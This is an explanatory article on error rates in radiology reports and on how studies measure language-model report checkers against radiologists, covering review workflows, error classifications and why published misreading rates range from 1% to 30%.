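# Error rates in radiology reporting and the human baseline for automated report checking

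## How radiology reports are written and checked

Radiologists are doctors who specialise in diagnosing disease from images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT, which assembles cross-sections from X-rays) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They write a report for the doctor who asked for the scan. Brady (2016), a radiologist in Cork, points out in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* that this report is usually their only chance to tell the other doctor what they think. Brady stresses that a report is an opinion. Two competent radiologists can disagree about the same scan without either being at fault.

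Radiology reports contain two broad kinds of error. A radiologist can misread the images, for instance by overlooking a tumour, or can read them correctly but end up with a mistake in the text, such as a fracture that is on the left in one paragraph and on the right in the next. Researchers and hospitals have begun to use software, mostly language models, to catch mistakes in the text, and some report that it does this as well as radiologists or better. How meaningful such a result is depends on how radiologists produce a report and how many people have already looked at it.

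### From the scan to the signature

An emergency doctor who orders a CT scan of the abdomen may leave an earlier operation or a known cancer out of the request, which can lead to errors in the report. Such omissions probably matter less than one would guess. In an experiment Brady cites, five experienced radiologists read the same plain X-rays twice, five months apart, first without clinical information and then with it. Their average accuracy rose from 77% to 80%.

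Next, someone examines the images. In a teaching hospital this is often a resident, a doctor training to be a radiologist. The resident may miss a swollen appendix, or see it and mistake it for normal bowel. The patient's earlier scans can help catch the mistake, if the resident opens them. Earlier reports can help too, but a resident who trusts one too readily will repeat its errors.

The resident then writes a report with two main parts. The *findings* describe what the images show, and the *impression* gives the radiologist's conclusion. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, the impression gives a specific diagnosis where possible and a list of candidates where appropriate, and only a brief report may omit it. Because the same facts appear in both parts, the parts can contradict each other,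 but a proofreader can also check one against the other without seeing the scan.

Radiologists commonly dictate their reports, and speech recognition software turns the dictation into text. Typists used to do this, and they served as second readers of sorts. At a South African teaching hospital, du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher (2015), in *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports*, found errors in 25.6% of 300 reports produced with speech recognition and 9.3% of 300 transcribed by typists. Brady quotes a signed report from the Cork department on an X-ray of a big toe, which contained the phrase "mild metatarsus penis various", presumably for metatarsus primus varus, an inward tilt of the bone behind the toe. Errors can now also come from software that composes text, such as the reporting software Microsoft sells, which drafts the impression itself.

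In PowerScribe One, Microsoft's reporting system, a resident's report remains a draft until the attending, the senior radiologist responsible for it, gives the final signature, according to Microsoft's *Resident workflow*. The attending can correct the draft, send it back or sign it. This review is the main opportunity to catch an error before the report becomes final, and a research group in Basel has measured how attendings use it.

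The reporting system at University Hospital Basel keeps successive versions of each report. Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, compared residents' drafts with the signed versions for 78,625 reports. Attendings added or deleted 4.1 words per report on average, in reports of about 131 words. CT and MRI reports drew more than six changes each and plain X-rays almost none. Four words led nearly every list: left, right, one and none. Attendings changed each of them once in every 9 to 14 reports. (In German "one" and "none" are *eine* and *keine*, a single consonant apart, which is hard on speech recognition.)

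A changed word in those counts is not necessarily an error, because attendings also add findings that the resident missed, move text and polish the wording. The counts may also leave out easier mistakes, because the resident had already gone through the case with an attending before sending the draft. Correction rates also vary widely with who wrote the draft. According to *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, which covered 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists, reviewers corrected 25% of reports from day shifts and 22% of those from night shifts, but the daytime rate was 61% for one junior and 13% for another.

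Senior review does not catch every error. At a hospital in Kunming, China, junior radiologists draft the reports and seniors with at least eight years' experience review them. For *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two senior radiologists rechecked the text of 95,582 of these reviewed reports, without the images, and found at least one error in 4,431 (4.6%).

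The emergency doctor in the example may not be able to wait for the attending, so hospitals release preliminary reports and doctors make decisions based on them. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* reports that the preliminary version differed from the reference report in 1,215 of 7,209 on-call CT reports (16.9%), and that the difference was clinically important in 433 (6% of all reports). When an attending corrects an error the next morning, the patient may already have gone home. The American College of Radiology asks radiologists to tell the treating doctor about any significant change as soon as possible.

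Signing turns the draft into the final report, the hospital's definitive record of the examination. Radiologists are supposed to proofread before they sign. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010) lists typing errors, missing words, and confusing or conflicting statements as things to look for. Many radiologists have nobody else to proofread for them. When an attending dictates a report and signs it at once, nobody else sees a draft, and the attending is badly placed to notice a wrong word in their own sentence. The Basel tool also had no earlier version of these reports to compare.

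Once a report is signed, radiologists correct it with an addendum, a dated supplement that leaves the original in place. A treating doctor may phone to ask why the report mentions the left kidney when the pain is on the right, or a radiologist reading the patient's next scan may notice something on the old one that the report missed. Either event can lead to an addendum, but errors that nobody notices never get one, so a count of addenda will always undercount errors.

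### Peer review, double reading and proofreading

Hospitals also check reports more systematically, and the word "review" covers several quite different activities.

In peer review, radiologists score a sample of their colleagues' earlier reports. The best-known programme is the American College of Radiology's RADPEER. A radiologist reading a new scan often compares it with the patient's previous one, and so forms a view of whether the earlier report was right. According to the College's *RADPEER* page, the radiologist then turns that view into a score. In PowerScribe's version of the scale, 1 means agreement and 3 means a discrepancy, and the reviewer can mark a disagreement as likely to matter clinically.

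Reviewing an earlier report while reading a new scan adds little work, since the radiologist would have looked at the old images anyway, but it produces a selective sample. According to Microsoft's *Peer review*, PowerScribe prompts for a review only when the same patient has an earlier report at the same site, on the same or a related kind of scan, by a different radiologist. This leaves out patients who never return for another scan and those who have their next scan at another hospital. Departments also decide how many reports to review. American facilities that want accreditation for CT or MRI must take part in some form of peer review, but the American College of Radiology's *RADPEER* (2019) guidance sets no minimum number of reviews per physician. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists treats review of 5% of studies as a sign of good practice. Brady is sceptical of the scores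 themselves, citing low participation and marked disagreement between reviewers who score the same discrepancy. The American College of Radiology has announced a successor, RADPEER QI, which adds case conferences and other tools for learning from mistakes.

In double reading, a second radiologist reads the same images, with or without seeing the first report. This can happen before the report is signed or long afterwards. It is the check that can reliably reveal a misreading, because the second reader may see a tumour that the first missed. It also takes the second radiologist about as long as the original reading, and it doesn't show which of the two is right when they disagree.

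Proofreading checks only the text of a report. A proofreader can notice that the findings describe a clear fracture line while the impression denies any fracture, but cannot detect a fracture that the first radiologist missed and did not mention.

It is hard to say what share of report errors a proofreader could not catch from the text alone, but data from one Chinese hospital allow a rough estimate. For *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) wanted real errors to test software on, so they collected 4,480 reports that staff in Wenzhou had modified. They removed reports whose errors could not be verified without the images, reports in which the radiologist had revised a misdiagnosis, and reports that were open to dispute. That left 1,363, so they excluded about 70% of the modified reports, though some of these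 were only open to dispute.

### Where software could sit

An automated report checker proofreads the text of a report and flags passages that look wrong, sometimes with a suggested correction. The setup can be very simple with a general language model. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025) wrote a single prompt telling the model to act as a radiology specialist. They listed the kinds of error to look for, including mistyped words, wrong numbers or units, and findings that do not match the impression, and requested a table of everything the model found. The model received no images. Other software does read the images. *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm* describes a test of one such program on chest X-rays whose reports had later received an addendum. That is automated double reading, so the results provide little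 evidence of how well a text checker works.

If an automated checker runs before the radiologist signs the report, the scan is still on screen and the radiologist can settle a query in seconds. Microsoft's *Quality Check* describes a narrow check of this kind already in PowerScribe. During dictation, the check compares the side in the report with the side in the order, and sex-specific anatomy with the patient's recorded sex. It would catch a report on the right wrist when the order was for the left, but not a contradiction between the findings and the impression.

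*RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that runs when radiologists at a hospital in Wuhan submit their reports. Within a few seconds, a pop-up lists any suspected errors, and the radiologist decides what to do; the software does not alter the text. The share of finished reports with an error of wording, side, unit or the like fell from 4.19% in the year before the checker was introduced to 0.85% in the sixteen months after. There was no control group, so other changes at the hospital could account for part of the fall. Two radiologists also annotated a reportedly random sample of 1,000 reports from the earlier period and agreed on 506 errors, about twelve times what a rate of 4.19% would suggest. Either the sample was not representative or the two figures measure different things.

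A checker can also run on reports that radiologists have already signed. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* tested a model on 800 verified emergency reports. A correct flag at this stage leads to an addendum and perhaps a phone call to the ward. Flags raised months later, in an audit, come too late to help most of the patients, but they can show a department which mistakes it keeps making. Computing costs matter little in choosing when to run a checker. Wang and colleagues put theirs at between $0.00035 and $0.00347 per report. The larger expense is the time radiologists spend answering flags, which depends on how many are false.

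### Hits, misses and false alarms

Four measures describe how well a checker performs. They can be defined with an invented example in which 10 of 200 reports contain an error and the checker flags 27 reports.

| | Contains an error | Error-free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

*Prevalence* is the share of reports that contain an error, here 10 of 200, or 5%, which is close to the rate in Kunming. *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty reports that the checker flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Studies that count individual errors instead of reports often call sensitivity the detection rate. *Specificity* is the share of error-free reports that the checker does not flag, here 171 of 190, or 90%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged reports that contain an error, here 8 of 27, or about 30%.

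Radiologists notice PPV in their daily work because it is the share of alerts that are correct. With this checker, 19 of the 27 alerts would be false despite a specificity of 90%, and the PPV would change with the prevalence of errors even if the software stayed the same. Wang and colleagues reported much better results for their chosen model, with sensitivity and specificity of 0.99 and a PPV of 0.90. All of these figures depend on who decides which reports contain an error, usually a few senior radiologists who talk through their disagreements.

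The same measures apply to a human proofreader. Together with the time spent on each report, they make up the human baseline that a checker has to beat. But radiologists do several different jobs while producing a report, and a study has to pick one. For their comparison with the software, Wang and colleagues gave three radiologists, with between three and ten years' experience, 300 reports to read without the images or the patient's history. An attending about to sign a resident's draft can open the scan, but has other drafts waiting. A checker might easily outperform the radiologists in the study and still add nothing to the attending's work. A claim that a checker performs better than radiologists therefore needs to specify which radiologists, what task they were doing, and how much time each report took.

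## What counts as an error in a radiology report

Any comparison between a checker and radiologists also depends on what the researchers counted as an error. Suppose a radiologist reports a chest X-ray as normal, and a year later the patient is found to have lung cancer. A colleague rereads the old X-ray and sees a faint shadow. The two readings differ, but it takes more argument to show that the first radiologist made an error, and still more to show negligence.

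### Error, discrepancy and negligence

Brady uses *error* only when the right answer is beyond dispute and the radiologist should have been able to reach it. *Errors in Radiology* (Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues, 2024) adds that the radiologist must have had everything needed to make the diagnosis. Sometimes a pathologist can establish whether a reading was wrong by examining tissue from surgery or an autopsy. Usually there is no such proof, so other radiologists decide, and an error then means a reading that differs greatly from what most of them would have reported.

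For most other cases Brady prefers the word *discrepancy*. Yee's *ECR* reports a talk at the European Congress of Radiology in which Brady defined it as the difference between the original report and either a later review of the images or the patient's eventual outcome. The term does not specify who was right. Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2024), in *Let us talk about mistakes*, point out that when two radiologists reasonably disagree, both may be wrong. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, a review that also covers human radiology, explains that two conflicting interpretations are enough to establish a discrepancy, but establishing an error requires a reference standard, which the study treats as the correct answer. So a study in which a second radiologist only rereads the scans measures discrepancies, even if its title refers to error rates.

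Other definitions of error are much broader. Sorantin and colleagues quote one from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine that covers any failure to find an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's problem, or to communicate it to the patient. Missing a tumour too small to show on the scan would seem to count as an error under this definition, though no radiologist could have reported it.

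Negligence is a legal judgement about care. A Wisconsin appeals court, in a ruling Brady quotes, held that the question is whether the physician used the skill and care of a reasonable physician, and not whether a reasonable physician should have detected the abnormality. A radiologist can go through an X-ray diligently, follow every procedure and still miss something that most colleagues would have found. (Equally, a careless reading may happen to be right.)

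Hindsight makes these distinctions hard to apply. People who know how a case ended tend to believe, wrongly, that they would have predicted it. Pesapane and colleagues compare this to the children's book *Where is Wally?*, in which you can't stop seeing Wally once you know where he is. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, whom Brady quotes, observed that jurors who can see an abnormality once it has been pointed out are hard to persuade that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. Hindsight often influences expert witnesses in the same way.

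### Perceptual and cognitive errors

Misreadings fall into two groups. In a perceptual error, the radiologist does not see an important abnormality on the images. *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes* (2015) defines a cognitive error as seeing the abnormality but misunderstanding its meaning or importance. For example, a resident who overlooks a swollen appendix makes a perceptual error, while one who sees it but mistakes it for normal bowel makes a cognitive error. Brady puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of the total and cognitive errors at 20–40%.

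A report often doesn't show which of these happened. If the resident wrote nothing about the appendix, they may never have noticed it, or they may have looked at it and judged it normal. Even a record of where the resident looked might not settle it. In an experiment Brady describes, researchers asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules on CT scans, and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty did not report the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those had looked straight at it.

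The most widely used finer classification comes from *Fool me twice* (Kim and Mansfield, 2014), which covers 656 examinations with delayed diagnoses. These were collected between 2002 and 2010 and discussed at problem case conferences in a US Army medical centre. Two radiologists agreed on what had gone wrong in each examination and found 1,269 errors of twelve types. Brady and *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* report each type as a share of all errors, while Sorantin and colleagues report each as a share of the examinations.

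| Type | What went wrong | Share of 1,269 errors | Share of 656 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reading | Radiologist did not report a visible abnormality | 42% | 82% |
| Satisfaction of search | Found one abnormality and stopped looking for others | 22% | 44% |
| Faulty reasoning | Saw an abnormality but gave it the wrong cause | 9% | 17% |
| Location | Missed a finding outside the area of interest, often at the edge of the images | 7% | 14% |
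| Satisfaction of report | Relied too heavily on an earlier report | 6% | 12% |
| Prior examination | Did not consult earlier scans or reports | 5% | 11% |
| Lack of knowledge | Saw a finding but did not know what it meant | 3% | 6% |
| Technique | Limits of the examination hid the finding | 2% | 4% |
| History | Had wrong or incomplete clinical information | 2% | 3% |
| Complacency (over-reading) | Made too much of a finding | 1% | 2% |
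| Complication | A procedure harmed the patient | under 1% | 1% |
| Poor communication | Correct reading did not reach the treating doctor | 0.08% | about 0% |

Papers can therefore report under-reading as 42% or 82% from the same data, depending on whether they divide by the number of errors or the number of examinations. The right-hand column adds up to far more than 100% because each examination contained almost two errors on average.

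The twelve types fit the perceptual and cognitive groups only roughly. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* counts under-reading, satisfaction of search and satisfaction of report as failures of detection, and together they make up 70% of errors. Adding location errors, which are also abnormalities the radiologist did not notice, brings the total to 77%. Both figures are within Brady's range for perceptual errors. Faulty reasoning, lack of knowledge and over-reading make up only 13%, below the usual range for cognitive errors, because several of the remaining types concern missing information and belong to neither group. The types also overlap. Faulty reasoning, lack of knowledge and complacency all involve a radiologist who saw a finding and misjudged it, so someone classifying the case years later has to guess the reason.

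The percentages also reflect how cases came to the conferences. All of them were delayed diagnoses, so an abnormality that everyone kept missing never entered the collection. In 30% of the cases, radiologists missed the abnormality again on a later examination, according to AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*. The collection also has almost no cases in which a radiologist reported a disease the patient did not have, although such false alarms are a familiar problem in breast screening. The table is therefore a good guide to why diagnoses come late, but not to how often radiologists make each kind of mistake in ordinary work.

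The scheme contains almost nothing about writing. Its one case of poor communication was a correct report that did not reach the doctor, and it has no type for a wrong side or a missing word. Brady notes that it omits badly written reports, a significant source of possible harm. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* calls left–right reversals, misspellings and gross measurement errors common, but explicitly excludes them from its review.

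### Errors in the text and errors in the images

For an automated checker that reads only reports, the important distinction is between *text-internal* errors, which a reader can recognise from the report alone, and *image-dependent* errors, which a reader can notice only by comparing the report with the scan or other outside evidence. For example, if a report describes clear lungs but the radiologist overlooked a nodule, the error is image-dependent.

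Whether an error can be seen in a report's text does not depend entirely on how the error arose. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, divide reporting into two steps, detecting abnormalities on the images and documenting them, and say that language models have been aimed at errors in the second. (This is a different Kim from the one who worked with Mansfield.) But some documentation errors can't be seen in the text, and some errors of judgement can, for instance when the findings describe a healed fracture and the impression calls it new.

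Some errors can be found from a report's text alone even though the text doesn't contradict itself. In one chest X-ray report that Kim and colleagues' software flagged correctly, the radiologist placed the tip of a catheter 3 cm below the point where the windpipe divides and called this the lower third of the inferior vena cava. That vein lies almost entirely in the abdomen, so a reader who knows some anatomy can spot the error without seeing the X-ray.

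The labels in checker studies can mislead. *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model caught 84% of "interpretive" errors and 89% of "factual" errors in head CT reports. Interpretive errors in this scheme are additions, omissions and substitutions in the report, and factual errors are wrong locations or numbers. The researchers expected a proofreader to find both kinds in the text, so the 84% does not measure whether GPT-4 can tell when a radiologist has misinterpreted a scan. The 2026 study uses the same labels. Six of the 18 real errors it found were interpretive in this sense, and none of them shows that the software can detect a misreading.

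Salam and colleagues go further by asking their text-only model to look for "interpretation errors", including under-reading. Without the images, a model cannot detect under-reading in Kim and Mansfield's sense. It could at most notice a finding that the radiologist described but left out of the impression. Pan and colleagues also mix errors in reading scans with errors in the text. They introduce their checker by citing an average daily error rate of 3–5%, then go straight on to spelling mistakes, wrong sides and wrong units. In Brady's review, that figure describes radiologists' errors in reading scans, most of which a text checker could never catch.

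*Omission* is the most ambiguous of these words. It can mean an abnormality the radiologist never saw, a finding that appears in one part of the report but not the other, or a word missing from a sentence. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment in which researchers planted 150 errors in reports, in five categories: omission, insertion, spelling, side confusion and other. A reader can't tell from the category alone whether a proofreader could have noticed what was missing. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) gives instructions for planting omissions that are almost impossible to notice from the report alone, because the report must still read naturally and coherently without the finding. This test makes sense for software that has something to compare the report with, but it would be unfair to a checker that sees only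 the altered report.

### Five hard cases

In a 1993 study Brady cites, radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. They identified signs of cancer in 41% when reading blind and in 75% when they knew about the later findings. All 75% are discrepancies. There is a fair case for calling the 41% errors, since a colleague could see the signs without hindsight, but in the other 34% the radiologists seem to have seen them only because they knew about the later findings.

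Routine counts rarely separate these groups. Noguchi, Yamashita and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of "visible in retrospect" to monitor false-negative findings in radiological reports*, searched a Japanese hospital's reports for phrases such as "looking back" and counted every previously unreported finding they found this way as a false negative. None of these false negatives is text-internal, and the radiologist who wrote the phrase usually had the newer scan on screen. The method also depends on radiologists being willing to record a colleague's miss. Noguchi and colleagues repeat Berlin's advice to write simply that the lesion was present on the earlier image, and to avoid words such as "missed" and "error".

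A radiologist reports a shadow in the lung as probably pneumonia, possibly a tumour, and it proves to be a tumour. By Brady's definition this is hardly an error, because the radiologist weighed the evidence and named the right diagnosis as a possibility. Leaving out a diagnosis that most colleagues would have included is different, and Sorantin and colleagues classify that as faulty reasoning.

Software that compares reports with images needs a rule for what counts as an error. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, give a language model the report and scores from an image classifier, a program that rates how strongly an X-ray supports each of nine findings. If a finding scores high but the report mentions it only as a possibility, the correct answer in their test is "hedging", a type of inconsistency. They say that uncertainty is not in itself an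 error and that this rule is a convention of the test. The test therefore flags suitably cautious reports when the classifier's high score is wrong.

Suppose a radiologist sees a tumour in the right kidney but dictates "left" in the findings and repeats it in the impression. The error is clerical rather than perceptual or cognitive, because the radiologist noticed the tumour and understood it. It could still lead a surgeon to the wrong kidney. It is also image-dependent, because the report is consistent and a proofreader would find nothing odd without seeing the images.

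Evidence other than the scan may help a checker find this wrong-side error. The check in PowerScribe that compares the report with the order would catch it if the order named a side. Some studies deliberately exclude that kind of evidence. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 study, instructs its model never to count a conflict between the report and the patient's history as an error. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) planted errors like this one, for example by moving a 12 mm lesion from the right frontal lobe to the left. A text checker has a chance of finding such an error only if the report gives the side somewhere else.

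Some typing errors, such as "pnuemonia", are obvious and don't affect how the patient is treated. Salam and colleagues' prompt covers such errors, so flagging one would count as a success. In Kim and colleagues' multipass study, however, the reviewers classed flagged typing errors as false positives. One example was a heading that read "s/p chest removal" ("s/p" means "status post", or after), although the body of the report made clear that a chest *tube* had been removed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their PPV of 16% is probably a lower bound, partly for this reason.

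When "no" is dropped before "fracture", the type of error depends on the rest of the report. If the findings say there is a fracture but the impression still says there is none, the error is text-internal because the report contradicts itself. If the report is only one line long, it reads as a plausible report of a fracture, and only the X-ray shows the error.

Even a visible contradiction may not show which statement is right. In one real report in the multipass study, the findings list "Bilateral pleural effusions" (fluid around both lungs), but the impression reads "No pneumothorax or bilateral pleural effusions". The findings have "No pneumothorax." just before the effusions, so the contradiction could come from a full stop in place of "or", or the patient may really have had effusions. A checker can find this error without the images, but someone has to look at the scan to correct it.

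### Which errors are clinically significant

Many studies count only clinically significant errors, usually defined by their consequences, since few people want alerts about spelling mistakes. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* counts an omission as significant if the absence of the finding would affect diagnosis, management or clinical decisions. Researchers must therefore predict the effect on a patient they usually never follow up. A stricter approach is to check whether care actually changed. A 2008 study of cancer CT scans, cited by Brady, recorded whether different readings led to a different cancer stage or treatment. But actual harm depends partly on luck. Brady relates an analogy with aviation, where it would be complacent to give an incident a low score because the aircraft happened to land safely.

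*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors into three levels. Insignificant errors are differences of style or harmless deviations, significant errors meaningfully alter clinical decisions, and critical errors, the highest level, are internal contradictions that severely undermine trust in the report. A contradiction can therefore rank highest even if nobody would have acted on it. A possible example from the multipass study is an ultrasound report on a newborn's brain that put a calcified vessel in the right thalamus in the findings and in the left in the impression. The vessel had not changed since the previous scan and everything else was normal. The reviewers counted the contradiction as a true error, although it is hard to see what any doctor would have done differently.

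Significant changes can be hard to distinguish from harmless ones. Lu and colleagues' guidelines for generating examples treat changing "left upper lobe nodule" to "pulmonary nodule" as altering the clinical meaning, but changing "hepatic lesion in segment 7" to "right hepatic lobe lesion" as harmless. Both changes make the location less specific. The second still gives the correct lobe, but a surgeon planning to remove the lesion might well want to know the segment.

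Most studies let radiologists decide what counts as an error, and their judgments can depend on whether they know the errors were planted. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues had a radiologist and a resident write the errors, and two other radiologists, who knew the errors were planted, confirmed that each was a plausible mistake with potential clinical consequences. *RadMatch* (2026) also planted only errors intended to be clinically significant, but the four radiologists who then marked up the reports did not know what had been planted. They graded 71% of the added findings insignificant, since an extra finding is often benign. Of all 1,582 errors they logged, they marked 29% as significant, with a higher share in chest reports (35%) than in abdominal ones (24%). A checker's score on "clinically significant errors" may therefore depend largely on errors that radiologists reading the report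 afresh would consider minor.

Researchers can also use a language model to grade the errors, which is cheaper but introduces its own bias. Lu and colleagues tested eight models on 200 pairs of reports that differed by a significant error and 200 pairs with only harmless differences. In a single step, GPT-5.1 recognised 98.5% of the significant differences but only 42.5% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most balanced, at 91.5% and 84%, but its score on the harmless pairs fell to 51% when the task was split into finding the differences and then grading them. Newer models may do better, but researchers who rely on a model to decide which errors matter need to check its grades against radiologists' grades for both significant and harmless differences.

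## Why published misreading rates run from 1% to 30%

Research on radiologists' mistakes began with tuberculosis screening. In the 1940s American health services X-rayed large groups of people to find the few with signs of the disease, and in 1944 a board of three chest specialists and two radiologists set out to compare the types of film available. *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (Garland, 1949) reports that the five read the same films independently. They were astonished to find that they disagreed with each other over apparently simple films, and sometimes with themselves when they read a film again.

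Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, gives the numbers. One expert picked out 56 of 1,256 full-size chest films as suggesting tuberculosis, and another picked out 100. When one of them reread the set a few months later, it turned out that the first reading had missed 22% of the films that the same expert now called positive. (An editorial in the same issue pointed out that these were faint, minimal lesions, and that X-rays show almost all gross disease.)

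L. Henry Garland, a California radiologist, studied reading errors for ten years. *Studies on the accuracy of diagnostic procedures* (Garland, 1959) reports that experienced radiologists missed 30% of the chest films that showed disease, reported disease on 2% of those that did not, and disagreed with their own earlier readings 20% of the time. Other radiologists told him that they would do better in everyday practice. Their everyday error rate would be lower even if they read no better.

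### One reader, two error rates

Garland explained this range with an invented example. In a set of 100 films, 10 are abnormal and 90 are normal. A radiologist misses three of the abnormal films and overreads two of the normal ones, reporting disease that isn't there.

| | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read correctly | 7 | 88 | 95 |
| Read wrongly | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

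The radiologist got 5 of 100 films wrong, an error rate of 5%. But the purpose of reading the films was to find the people with disease, and the radiologist missed 3 of the 10 who had it, an error rate of 30%. Both rates are correct, because the first is a share of all the films and the second is a share of the people with disease.

Garland also offered a combined figure of about 32%, which adds the overreading rate (2 films out of 90) to the 30%. This figure is best ignored because it adds percentages of two different groups, so a reader who got every film wrong would score 200%.

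The two valid rates are linked by simple arithmetic:

overall error rate = (share of films that are abnormal × miss rate) + (share that are normal × overreading rate)

In the example, the overall error rate is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.022, or about 5%. This rate changes a great deal with the share of abnormal films in the set, even if the same radiologist always misses 30% of the abnormal films and overreads 2.2% of the normal ones. The last column shows the error rate from calling every film normal without looking at it.

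| Share of films that are abnormal | This radiologist's overall error rate | Calling every film normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50% | 16% | 50% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 1% |

When fewer than about 3% of films are abnormal, someone who calls every film normal without looking has a lower error rate than a radiologist who misreads about 3% of films. An overall error rate therefore means little in a screening programme without the miss rate.

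### Where the 30% and the 3–5% come from

Reviews usually quote radiologist error rates of 3–5% of examinations in day-to-day work and about 30% when researchers look back at past studies. Brady takes both figures from Leonard Berlin.

The 30% comes almost entirely from collections of abnormal examinations. In 1976 researchers at the University of Missouri reported that rate for staff radiologists reading chest X-rays, bone X-rays and examinations of the gut. In studies of barium enemas, an X-ray examination of the bowel, the average reader missed 30% of the visible lesions. The rate varies widely even when only abnormal cases are counted. Brady lists three studies of lung cancer on plain chest X-rays. Radiologists missed 19% of the cancers in one and 40% in another. In the third, people who knew where the tumours had eventually appeared could see 90% of the cancers on earlier films, in one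 case from 53 months before. None of the three rates includes the normal chest X-rays that the same radiologists read correctly.

The everyday figure rests largely on three series with an ordinary mixture of normal and abnormal examinations:

- Researchers at the University of Texas reviewed readings at six community hospitals and found a mean error rate of 4.4%. Galloway (2011), in *Auditing Radiology Reports*, adds that the review covered 35 radiologists over seven years, and that the reviewers judged 3% of readings to be below the standard of care.
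- The RADPEER pilot covered more than 250 radiologists and 20,000 examinations. The rate was 3–3.5%.
- Soffa and colleagues found 3.48% in 6,703 cases read by 26 radiologists.

Error rates of 30% and 4% can describe the same skill over different denominators, as in Garland's example, but only when few of the films are abnormal. A radiologist who misses 30% of abnormal films and overreads 2.2% of normal ones will have an overall error rate of 4% only if about 6% of the films are abnormal. With no overreading, the share would have to be 13%. Shares that low are plausible in a tuberculosis survey. In Yerushalmy's data, at least three of the five readers agreed on 61 positive films out of 1,256, just under 5%. But hospitals scan people because a doctor suspects that something is wrong, and presumably find something in far more than 13% of them. If half of the examinations were abnormal, the same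 radiologist would have an overall error rate of 16%, four times the rate found in the everyday series.

So at least one of the two figures is a poor guide to ordinary work, and probably both are. Collections of abnormal cases over-represent difficult ones, since studies of missed cancers seldom include large, obvious tumours. The everyday series count only the errors that a reviewer noticed, and a reviewer can miss the same faint shadow as the first reader.

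### Larger series with lower rates

More recent series are much larger than the three behind the 3–5%, and many of their rates are lower. In *On-Call Radiology Resident Discrepancies*, Mellnick, Raptis and colleagues (2016) counted 2,169 discrepancies in 153,420 examinations, or 1.4%, that residents read after hours over two years at a teaching hospital in St Louis. They classed ten as critical. By the time the discrepancies were found, 502 of the patients had left the hospital. Diagnostic Imaging's *Rates of Critical Discrepancies for On-call Resident Radiologists* reports that attendings reviewed the readings face to face at the end of each shift, and that residents did not read MRI or the most urgent stroke angiograms. More senior staff read those, so the 1.4% leaves out some of the hardest work.

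*Radiology resident preliminary reporting in an independent call* gives a major discrepancy rate of 1.7%. Ninety-three residents reported 416,413 studies, but senior radiologists scored only 135,902 of them. The true rate is below 1.7% if the seniors were more likely to score reports they disagreed with, and above it if they tended to fix discrepancies without scoring them.

The lowest rates come from teleradiology companies, whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals. Galloway cites a 2005 series of 124,870 cases read by ten radiologists at one American company, with a rate of 1.0%. In *Radiologist age and diagnostic errors* (2023), Lamoureux, Hanna and colleagues found a mean error rate of 0.5% in 1.9 million preliminary readings by 361 radiologists in 2019.

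This last count included a misreading only if the client hospital reported it to the company and a committee of the company's radiologists then judged it an error. The researchers sensibly left out 93,963 examinations from hospitals that had reported no discrepancy all year, because they could not tell a hospital with no errors from one that never sent feedback. But a hospital that reported only one of many errors would still have been included.

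A larger sample does not correct for errors that are never reported. *Interpretations of Examinations Outside of Radiologists' Fellowship Training* (Chong, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) drew on 5.9 million examinations from a national teleradiology databank, enough to remove nearly all the random variation from a rate. But Galloway warns that studies from large teleradiology services depend on client sites to report discrepancies.

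### What happens when someone checks every report

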